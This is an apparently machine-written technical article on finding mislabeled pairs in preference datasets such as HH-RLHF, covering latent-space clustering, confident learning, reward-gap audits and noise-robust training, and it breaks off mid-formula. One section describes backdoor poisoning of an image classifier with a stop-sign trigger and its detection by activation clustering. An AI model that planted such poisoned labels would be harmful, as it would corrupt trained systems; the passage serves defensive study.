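# Auditing preference datasets by clustering annotated examples in a model's latent space

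## Preference pairs, activations and what a cluster can show

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers train language models on these datasets to make the models' answers more helpful, safer or better written. The larger datasets contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read, and some of the labels are wrong. Clustering is one way to look for these errors without reading every pair. An auditor uses a language model to turn each pair into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and groups pairs with similar vectors. The auditor then reads samples from the groups, along with pairs that don't fit their group's pattern.

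### How developers train on preference pairs

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes building a preference dataset as three sampling steps. First comes a prompt, often from a human annotator. Language models then usually generate two responses, and finally an annotator, usually human, picks the better one. The responses limit what can be learned from the label. For example, if both refuse a request, a preference between them contains no information about refusing.

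An AI judge can pick the preferred response instead, sometimes by applying written principles (constitutional feedback). Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes how an AI judge was used for OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Several models from a pool of twenty answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one.

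The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide into three stages. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good examples, trains a reward model on the preference pairs to give each response a score, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. To connect scores with labels, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula:

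P(chosen wins) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability.

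Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. In the last stage of RLHF, training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. That problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues rearrange to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

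The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and is impractical to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

L = −E log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

In these formulas, x is the prompt, y is any response, and y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y given x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the frozen reference model. β is a positive constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and E is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

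Under this loss, a wrongly labeled pair can affect training much more than a correctly labeled one. The loss weights each pair's gradient by σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen), where r̂ is the score implied by the model's probabilities, β log [π/π_ref]. At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so every weight is one half. Suppose the model later learns to rank a certain pair correctly, with a score gap of 3. The pair's weight is then 0.05 if its label is right and 0.95 if its label is wrong, so the wrong label pushes the model about twenty times as hard, and toward the wrong ranking.

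### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which is often thousands of numbers long. To get one vector for a whole response, researchers often average the activations at a single layer over the response's tokens, which is called mean pooling.

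Whether chosen and rejected responses separate in activation space depends partly on which tokens are averaged. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared the activations of chosen and rejected responses in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The two groups mostly overlapped but had distinct centers, which merged when they shuffled the labels. The separation also vanished when they averaged over the prompt as well as the response, presumably because both responses share the prompt. Even with only the response tokens, the signal in a single response is modest. A linear classifier on the activations told chosen from rejected responses more than 75% of the time at best on the Nectar dataset, but only about 60% of the time on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree on roughly 63% of pairs.

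A text embedding is also a vector for a text, but it comes from a separate model built to place similar texts close together. Movva and colleagues use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small for this. An auditor can use embeddings without access to the internals of the model being trained. Activations require that access, but because they come from the model itself, they reflect distinctions it already makes. In either case, each text becomes a point in a high-dimensional space, called the latent space.

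The usual measure of closeness in latent space is cosine similarity. It is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. Whatever those lengths, the result is +1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Texts that are close in an embedding space do not necessarily agree. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) compared a statement that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics with two others. A standard embedding model gave a cosine of 0.87 for the one that copied its wording but reversed its position, and only 0.82 for the one that took the same position in different words. On 875 similar tests, BGE-large, a widely used model, ranked the agreeing text higher just 6.3%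 of the time. The embedding did contain information about positions, but subject and wording outweighed it in the full vector. When the researchers used people's votes on the topic to pick out the relevant directions, the cosine fell to −0.74 for the reversed copy and rose to 0.99 for the agreeing statement.

### Grouping prompts and grouping differences

K-means and Ward's method are two standard ways to group points. In k-means, the auditor chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centers, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns k clusters even if the data have no natural groups, and different starting centers can give different results. Ward's method starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose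 union adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster centers. The merges form a tree, which the auditor can cut into as many groups as seem useful. A nearest-neighbor search retrieves the few points closest to a given one, without forming groups, so that the auditor can check whether their labels agree.

The clusters depend less on the algorithm than on the vectors it is given. Prompts cluster mostly by topic. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which presents a collection of real conversations with chatbots, ran k-means on prompts from 100,000 conversations and found twenty clusters, including several about coding and others about business questions or help with writing. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where users vote between two models' answers, found 600 clusters of prompts, from poetry to medical queries, using the same embedding model that Movva and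 colleagues apply to responses. A later analysis of the LMSYS conversations, *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), found 29 topics, including databases, astronomy and fashion advice. Clusters can still follow topics when the responses are included. *STAR* (2024), a study of deliberate attempts to elicit bad behavior from models, applied Ward's method to whole dialogues and found twenty thematic groups.

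Topic clusters can help an auditor find prompts that the same rule should cover, but they do not show which rule the labels follow. A cluster of medical questions, for example, can contain both good and bad labels.

A difference vector is the vector of the chosen response minus the vector of the rejected response. It reflects the preference label, since swapping the two responses multiplies it by −1. Whatever the responses have in common, including much of the topic, tends to cancel. The way reward models compute scores is another reason to look at differences. Rafailov and colleagues note that a reward model is often a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs one number. This layer computes a response's score as w·h plus a constant, where h is the activation vector the layer receives and w is a fixed direction. The gap between two scores is then w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), which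 depends only on the difference vector.

In the OLMo 2 data, clusters built from such vectors correspond to behaviors. Xiao and Aranguri used activations from the model before DPO to compute difference vectors for the training pairs and for the changes that DPO made to the model's answers on test prompts. They then sorted the table of cosine similarities between the two sets by Ward's method, the same algorithm that produced themes for *STAR*. One cluster contained training pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Another contained pairs with the opposite pattern, and others reflected changes in formatting or wordier greetings.

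These clusters are only possible reasons for the annotators' choices. If the chosen response is both more polite and more accurate, the difference vector reflects both, even though the annotator may have cared about only one. Movva and colleagues break up differences of text embeddings with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites a vector as a few active features). They also caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

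### Seven pairs in two dimensions

Suppose that responses differ in only two ways: how far they comply with a harmful request, and how long they are. Each pair's difference vector, chosen minus rejected, then has two coordinates, compliance and length. In five pairs, the chosen response refuses, the rejected one complies, and the refusal is slightly longer, so the vectors lie near (−1, 0.2). A sixth pair's vector is (0.9, −0.1), and a seventh's is (0.05, 0.9).

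For the sixth pair, the products of the coordinates add up to (−1)(0.9) + (0.2)(−0.1) = −0.92. The vectors have lengths 1.020 and 0.906, so their cosine is −0.92/0.923, or −0.996.

| Pairs | Difference vector | Cosine with the group of five | Cosine after exchanging the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to five | near (−1, 0.2) | about 1 | about −1 |
| Six | (0.9, −0.1) | −0.996 | 0.996 |
| Seven | (0.05, 0.9) | 0.14 | −0.14 |

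The sixth pair points in almost exactly the opposite direction from the group, and swapping its responses would bring it into line, as a reversed label would. The seventh pair is nearly at right angles to the group. Its two responses comply to about the same degree and differ mainly in length, so swapping them would not make the pair resemble the others, and the pair is merely atypical.

A clustering algorithm can obscure this distinction. With two clusters, the best k-means solution puts the first five pairs in one and the sixth and seventh in the other, for a total squared distance of 0.86. Leaving the sixth pair on its own and grouping the seventh with the first five would give 1.33. Ward's method also joins the sixth and seventh pairs. An auditor who deleted or reversed every pair in the smaller cluster would treat an unusual pair as an error.

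Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and their mirror images are less exact. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the OLMo 2 pairs by cosine similarity with a probe. A probe is a direction in activation space that represents a behavior, here complying with harmful requests that have an added formatting instruction. The five highest pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.59, and in each the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. The five lowest scored between −0.57 and −0.63, and in each the chosen response refused while the rejected one complied.

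### Which side is wrong

The seven points don't show that the five labels are correct. If the requests only sounded harmful and the annotators' instructions called for answering them, the five labels would be wrong and the sixth would be right, but the coordinates and cosines would be the same. An auditor who calls the sixth pair mislabeled is relying either on the majority or on having read the pairs against the annotators' instructions.

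Training has the same symmetry. If every label in a dataset is reversed and the direction w is reversed too, a linear reward model fits exactly as well as before. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes a version of DPO that estimates how far to trust each label. Its objective has the same value if all the labels are reversed and all the trust is inverted. To settle the direction, the method assumes that most labels are right, and it adopts this assumption by starting from an ordinary DPO fit.

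That assumption weakens as errors accumulate. According to *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), if a known share ε of the labels is reversed at random, the bound on the error of a corrected form of DPO grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). The factor is 1.25 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 2.5 at 30% and 10 at 45%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. The relevant share for a clustering audit is the one inside each cluster. If an AI judge makes the same mistake on every prompt of one kind, a dataset with 5% wrong labels overall can contain a cluster where most labels are wrong, and the majority there would mislead the audit.

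Close calls are also hard to audit because an annotator will sometimes prefer the slightly worse of two similar responses, so one label is weak evidence that anything went wrong. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for an auditor who has one label per pair and knows the true scores. If reversed and intact labels are equally likely beforehand, the chance of misjudging whether a label is reversed is at least 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the true gap in score. That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Finding every reversed label among n pairs requires gaps of about log n. For the 378,000 pairs in OLMo 2's DPO data, that is almost 13, a gap so wide that an honest annotator would prefer the worse response about once in 378,000 comparisons. No real dataset consists only of such easy choices, so a realistic goal for an audit is to find the flagrant errors.

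### Mislabeled, inconsistent and atypical pairs

A pair can stand out for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A mislabeled pair's label contradicts the standard the annotator was meant to apply. Inconsistent pairs are similar to each other, but their labels follow opposite rules. An atypical pair is unlike most others in the dataset, whether its label is right or wrong.

These kinds correspond roughly to a scheme for ordinary labeled data by George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. They ask how many examples lie in a region of the data and whether their labels agree. If a region has many examples and nearly all share a label, a different label is probably an error. If it has many examples but the labels are evenly split, none should count as an error. If examples are scarce, an auditor can hardly tell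 a mistake from a rare case, and a mixture of labels may mark a real boundary between two categories. To apply this scheme to difference vectors, an auditor has to treat a vector and its negative as the same point and read the sign as the label.

The sixth pair in the invented example then sits in a crowded region with five neighbors of the opposite sign, and is probably mislabeled if the majority is right. If there had been three pairs near (−1, 0.2) and three near (1, −0.2), the labels would be inconsistent. Someone would have to decide which rule the model should learn, or find a difference between the prompts that justifies both. The seventh pair has no close neighbors, so the other six can't help determine whether its label is correct.

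Deleting atypical pairs can remove useful examples. George and colleagues point out that rare examples can supply the last few percentage points of a classifier's accuracy and much of what it learns about underrepresented groups. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) contains an early form of this warning: a filter may discard a correctly labeled exception to a general rule because it looks like an error. The paper also notes that a filter trained on faulty data will itself make some mistakes. The same is true of an audit that takes its majorities from the dataset it is checking.

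### Activation clustering in poisoned classifiers

Researchers were looking for bad labels among activations before preference datasets for chatbots existed. In 2018 their concern was poisoning, in which an attacker adds falsely labeled examples with a hidden trigger to a classifier's training data. One test in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labeled as speed limits. A classifier trained on these pictures reads ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit sign.

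Chen and colleagues trained a network on the suspect data and collected the activations of its last hidden layer. They grouped the activations by class label, reduced them to ten dimensions and ran k-means with two clusters inside each class. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with nearly 100% accuracy. The same procedure on the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate.

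Because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the researchers needed other ways to tell whether a class was poisoned. One test compared the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a poisoned class split according to the share of its images that were poisoned. Treating the smaller cluster as the poisoned one assumes that the attacker controls less than half of the class. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how the new network classified the images in it. The new network mostly gave legitimate images their existing label and poisoned images the label of the class they had been taken from. The researchers could then repair the network by restoring the true labels and continuing training, or by removing the poisoned images and training again from the start.

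*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean images do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel.

The method relied heavily on class labels. Training had taught the network to tell stop signs from speed limit signs, so a stop sign mislabeled as a speed limit still produced activations much like those of other stop signs, and the auditor could restore its true label. "Chosen" and "rejected" are not classes of this kind, because a refusal can rightly be chosen for one prompt and rejected for another. Sorting responses by label therefore leaves refusals on both sides, and an auditor who finds a suspicious cluster of pairs has no true class to check it against.

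## How many labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are wrong: estimates from label-noise detection

HH-RLHF is a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic published in 2022 for training helpful and harmless assistants. Its training set contains 160,800 preference pairs. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes how crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses. For the helpfulness part, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness part, they tried to get harmful answers from the models and chose the less harmful one.

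Some of the labels are plainly wrong. *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs* (Mauck and Mueller, 2023) shows a pair whose prompt asks how to make a piñata. The rejected response explains how, while the chosen one only describes what a piñata is. The article promotes Cleanlab's software for finding such errors and gives examples but no overall error rate. Later estimates range from about a quarter to nearly two fifths, but they don't all count the same thing.

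### Confident learning

Confident learning uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. The auditor divides the dataset into, for example, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. After five rounds, every example has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label. For each class, the auditor then averages the predicted probability of that class over all the examples labeled with it, and uses this mean confidence as the class's threshold. If an example's predicted probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold, the auditor flags the example as a likely error.

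For preference pairs, the two classes can be "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", with the responses in random order. Suppose the mean confidence is 0.70 for both classes. If a pair's recorded label gets a held-out probability of 0.22, the opposite label gets 0.78, which is above 0.70, so the auditor flags the pair. If the recorded label gets 0.45, the opposite label gets 0.55, which is still the higher probability but is below 0.70, so the auditor doesn't flag the pair.

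The threshold gives less protection when the classifier can barely predict the labels. Suppose a classifier gives every recorded label a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. If those probabilities are accurate, 60% of labels get 0.6 and 40% get 0.4, so the threshold, which is the mean confidence, is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Every label at 0.4 has an opposite at 0.6, which exceeds the threshold, so the auditor flags 40% of the dataset. Those labels might be wrong, or the classifier might lack the information that people used to choose them.

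*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the procedure and reports label problems in datasets such as ImageNet and Amazon Reviews. However, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, did not always match the errors people recognized.

### The 39% estimate

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used the open-source Cleanlab library, which implements confident learning, to estimate the share of wrong labels in five datasets:

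| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The HH-RLHF count of 321,600 is exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the classifier judged each response alone. The paper's method also supports this reading, since it trains on single responses that each have their own score. Three of the datasets supply such scores: a helpfulness rating in HelpSteer, an overall score in UltraFeedback and a severity-of-harm level in PKU-SafeRLHF. HH-RLHF has no such scores, so presumably every chosen response was labeled positive and every rejected response negative. The paper's appendix doesn't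 confirm either inference, because it names Cleanlab without describing the classifier or how HH-RLHF and SHP were labeled.

If that is what happened, the procedure turned a relative label into an absolute one. "Chosen" means only that a response was better than the other response to the same prompt. Consider two pairs with correct labels, where the numbers stand for the true quality of each response:

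| Response | True quality | Label when judged alone | Better than average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, chosen | 2 | Good | Yes |
| Pair A, rejected | 1 | Bad | Yes |
| Pair B, chosen | −1 | Good | No |
| Pair B, rejected | −2 | Bad | No |

A classifier that recognizes quality perfectly would contradict two of the four labels even though both pairs are in the right order, so the estimated error rate would be 50% for a dataset with no errors.

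A weak classifier could also produce a figure near 39%. Galatolo and Beloucif's classifier, which also judged responses one at a time, was wrong about 40% of the time on HH-RLHF. In the invented case above, confident learning flags exactly the labels that the classifier gets wrong. The estimate for SHP is almost 48%, close to what random guessing would give.

No one can convert 125,334 flagged responses into a number of mislabeled pairs. The flagged responses could come from anywhere between 39% of the pairs, if both responses in each affected pair were flagged, and 78%, if only one was. Also, a flag on one response doesn't show that the other was better.

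The low estimates show that a classifier could predict the labels, but those labels may still be wrong, because an AI judge's consistent mistakes are easy to predict too. The 39% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many preferences in HH-RLHF are wrong, and we can infer little about which annotators were more careful from the gap between it and the 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Reward models that contradict their training labels

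An older approach keeps the pairs intact. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged this gap over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label. The average gap was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied it, and 0.003 for a pair with two nearly interchangeable questions about a running routine.

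Wang and colleagues then compared the gaps with GPT-4's labels on held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero and 16% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. They also sorted the training pairs by gap, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The models from the two lowest groups predicted held-out human labels less accurately than random guessing, and flipping the labels in those groups improved them. This is good evidence that many of the flagged labels contradict the rest of HH-RLHF, because the held-out pairs played no part in training. But the held-out labels came from the same dataset and may share its mistakes.

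Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found a similar share using a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. The model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs. An earlier version, trained only on the other three datasets, did so in 43%. Training on HH-RLHF brought the model's rankings of many pairs into line with the human labels, but it also reversed rankings that had matched the labels in 8% of the dataset.

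To check whether the human label or the reward model was right when they disagreed, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label every response as helpful or not and harmless or not. On 73% of pairs, these labels gave no reason to prefer either response. On the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model also agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when both disagreed with it. Real labeling errors would produce this pattern. Some of the disagreements probably come from the reward model, though. When the researchers had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels dropped from 74% to 71%.

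The 25% and 26% figures depend on the size of the reward model and how long it was trained, as well as on the quality of the labels. Both groups scored pairs their models had already trained on, whereas confident learning uses held-out predictions. A large enough reward model, trained for long enough, could memorize every label and produce no negative gaps.

### What people find when they relabel the pairs

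In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their lab relabel 160 HH-RLHF pairs, 80 each from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Unlike the crowdworkers, these annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, the response marked as rejected in the dataset was better in 25% of pairs, and both responses were bad in another 25%. With only 160 pairs, sampling error alone could move either figure by about seven percentage points.

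One clear mistake involved a user who liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The chosen response kept discussing board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Other pairs had two bad responses. In some of these, both gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat on an exam, and the crowdworkers had to choose one anyway, so flipping the label would not help.

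The three annotators also often disagreed with each other, with an agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yeh and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to subjective questions, different criteria and different views of how serious a flaw was. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) similarly found that annotators often disagree because their perspectives differ, not because someone made a mistake.

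The number of wrong labels depends on how many pairs have a better response at all. Two very different datasets would produce the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. In the first, every pair has a better response, and each annotator independently picks it with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.63 when a is about 0.755, so roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. In the second, annotators always pick the better response in 26% of pairs and choose at random in the other 74%, where neither response is better. They agree on 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 63% of pairs, and no label is wrong.

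HH-RLHF is probably between the two. The 73% of pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference look like the second case, but the relabeled sample contains real errors, as in the first. A reasonable estimate is that a careful second annotator would reverse a quarter of the labels. The share of clear mistakes is probably smaller, since some of those reversals would be on pairs where the two responses are about equally good.

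### Judging labels with a model that learned from them

A reward model trained on HH-RLHF learns from the same labels it is used to check, so it will miss any mistake that the crowdworkers made consistently. Audits based on clusters or nearest neighbors have the same limitation because they also rely on those labels.

Training results can't fully settle which labels are wrong. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models learn faster and generalize better from the half of HH-RLHF with the lowest loss than from the half with the highest. But a low loss means that a reward model can easily fit the label. The result shows that reward models learn the common pattern well from low-loss pairs, and it would be much the same whether the high-loss pairs were mislabeled or merely difficult.

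An outside judge, such as GPT-4, doesn't depend on the labels under audit, but it applies its own standard. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models did better on the original held-out labels than models trained on corrected data, while the models trained on corrected data were more stable on labels from GPT-4. They concluded that ordinary training had overfitted to errors, but the results would look similar if the crowdworkers and GPT-4 used different standards. Two models that agree aren't necessarily independent either, and Revel and colleagues warn of circularity when language models are used to assess the alignment of other language models.

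*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, notes that when error rates vary from one example to the next, they generally can't be worked out from the noisy labels alone. Its method therefore requires reliable labels for a small part of the data, 5% in the main experiments. For HH-RLHF, that would be about 8,000 pairs, fifty times as many as Yeh and colleagues relabeled.

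### Training around bad labels instead of correcting them

Some methods leave the dataset as it is and change how the model learns from it. The simplest is label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues used for suspicious pairs. Training uses targets such as 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, instead of 1 and 0, so a wrong label has less influence.

SelectiveRM, the method for which Pan and colleagues made their noise estimates, uses distance in latent space to decide which examples to ignore. The vectors are activations from the last layer of a frozen reward model, not embeddings from a separate text-embedding model. During training, SelectiveRM compares recorded labels with the new model's current predictions, both for the same example and for others. Matching the label of example i with the prediction for example j has a cost:

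cost(i, j) = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(y_i, ŷ_j)

Here z_i and z_j are the two activation vectors, y_i is the recorded label, ŷ_j is the prediction, and ℓ is a loss that grows as the label and prediction diverge. An algorithm then searches for the matching with the lowest total across all pairs. It has to match only a share κ of the data, so it leaves out the examples that would add the most to that total, and these have no effect on that training step. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags.

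Suppose a response is labeled "bad", but the model gives it and its close neighbors a 95% probability of being good. With the usual logarithmic loss, matching its label to any of those predictions adds a penalty of at least −log 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with about 0.05 for a neighbor labeled "good". Matching it to a response that the model considers bad also adds a large penalty, because that response is far away. If the algorithm can leave some examples unmatched, the response labeled "bad" will be among the first it leaves out.

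Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM by flipping 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF and measuring errors on untouched test data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057 with SelectiveRM. A version that left examples out without using distance in latent space reached 0.062, so most of the improvement came from leaving examples out rather than from using the distance.

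These tests are also easier than a real audit because artificially flipped labels tend to contradict those of neighboring examples, which SelectiveRM depends on. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors form a consistent pattern. They didn't test it on HH-RLHF, where their rule for κ would exclude 39% of the responses based on the doubtful estimate above.

CleanRM leaves nothing out. It uses the trusted labels to estimate two probabilities for each response x: μ(x), the chance that a good response has the label "bad", and ν(x), the chance that a bad one has the label "good". It then replaces the ordinary loss for a response labeled "good" with

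ℓ̃(good) = [(1 − ν) ℓ(good) − μ ℓ(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and uses the mirror image for a response labeled "bad". If μ and ν are correct, the errors cancel on average. With both at 0.2, for example, a good response has the right label 80% of the time. The average loss is 0.8 × ℓ̃(good) + 0.2 × ℓ̃(bad), which works out to exactly ℓ(good), the loss that a perfect label would give.

When the simulated error rate varied from response to response, CleanRM predicted the true labels better than SelectiveRM on all three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it explained 80% of the variance, against 77% for SelectiveRM and 65% for ordinary training. CleanRM estimates a separate error rate for each response. When the researchers used one rate for the whole dataset instead, the variance explained on HelpSteer fell from 34% to 10%. But CleanRM handles only labels on single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave the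 extension to preference pairs for future work.

### A comparison of thirteen cleaning methods

Yeh and Li compared thirteen ways to clean preference data, none of which groups pairs in latent space. Eight of the methods delete or flip pairs in which a model prefers the rejected response:

- Two use scores from GPT-4o.
- Two train eight reward models on the dataset itself and act on the pairs with the lowest average gap, much as Wang and colleagues did.
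- Four use a committee of six public reward models and act when either all six or more than half prefer the rejected response.

The other five rely on rules of thumb, such as how complex a prompt is or how much it helps a model predict the response.

Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on the results with DPO and had a separate reward model score the trained model's answers. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column:

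| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee majority, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

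Deleting the pairs that a majority of the committee voted against gave the highest score on all four datasets. On HH-RLHF, it also gave higher scores than no cleaning with each of the eight training algorithms and five base models that Yeh and Li tried. But on HelpSteer2, it lowered the scores of three of the five base models.

Deleting flagged pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. Five of the detection methods come in both versions, and deleting did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had voted against and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Flipping a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and if the label was correct, flipping makes it wrong.

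HH-RLHF was a partial exception. Flipping the pairs that the committee majority voted against raised the score from 6.00 to 7.01. When Yeh and Li acted only on unanimous votes, flipping pairs scored higher (6.84) than deleting them (6.28). This supports the view that many labels in HH-RLHF are reversed.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. As Yeh and Li raised the share of HH-RLHF that they deleted by reward gap from 10% to 40%, the score went from 6.14 to 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend. The table shows only the best of these four scores, which makes the method look better. The committee's large gains are more convincing, but the reward models that chose the data may favor the same kinds of responses as the separate reward model that graded the result. Two alternative graders also ranked committee-majority deletion first on HH-RLHF, although one is closely related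 to a member of the committee.

A higher score after cleaning doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong. One rule of thumb ignored the labels and kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, yet it scored 6.72 on HH-RLHF, higher than deletion by GPT-4o or by reward gap. Yeh and Li note that without known correct labels, they can't say how many errors each method missed or how many correctly labeled pairs it flagged.

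The benchmark also tests noise-robust training as a substitute for cleaning. Yeh and Li included a corrected form of DPO that assumes a known share of labels were reversed at random. Without cleaning, it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, with 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Deleting the pairs that the committee majority voted against raised the 4.24 to 5.39, still below ordinary DPO's score on the original data.

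## Similar prompts with conflicting labels in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2

A wrong label can be easier to notice next to a similar, correctly labeled case. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) describe an audit at Google that applies this idea to HH-RLHF and to HelpSteer2, a smaller dataset of rated responses. They find records with similar prompts and measure whether one record's label makes a language model more or less confident in another's. A stronger model then reads the most suspicious cases. They find similar prompts with a separate text-embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, instead of the activations of the model being trained.

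### How the audit scores a label

Song and colleagues link each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbors. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then computes the likelihood of the recorded label, which in HH-RLHF is the number of the response that the annotator chose. It does this once with no example and once for each neighbor, with the neighbor's prompt and label shown first. The likelihood shift from neighbor j to pair i is

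ΔLL(j→i) = log p(y_i | x_i, x_j, y_j) − log p(y_i | x_i)

where x is the text to be judged and y is the recorded label. *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models* (2023) used the same kind of subtraction to rate training examples by how much they helped a model with other tasks.

The exemplified advantage summarizes the shifts that a pair receives from its neighbors. Written as a plain average over the k neighbors in N(i), it is

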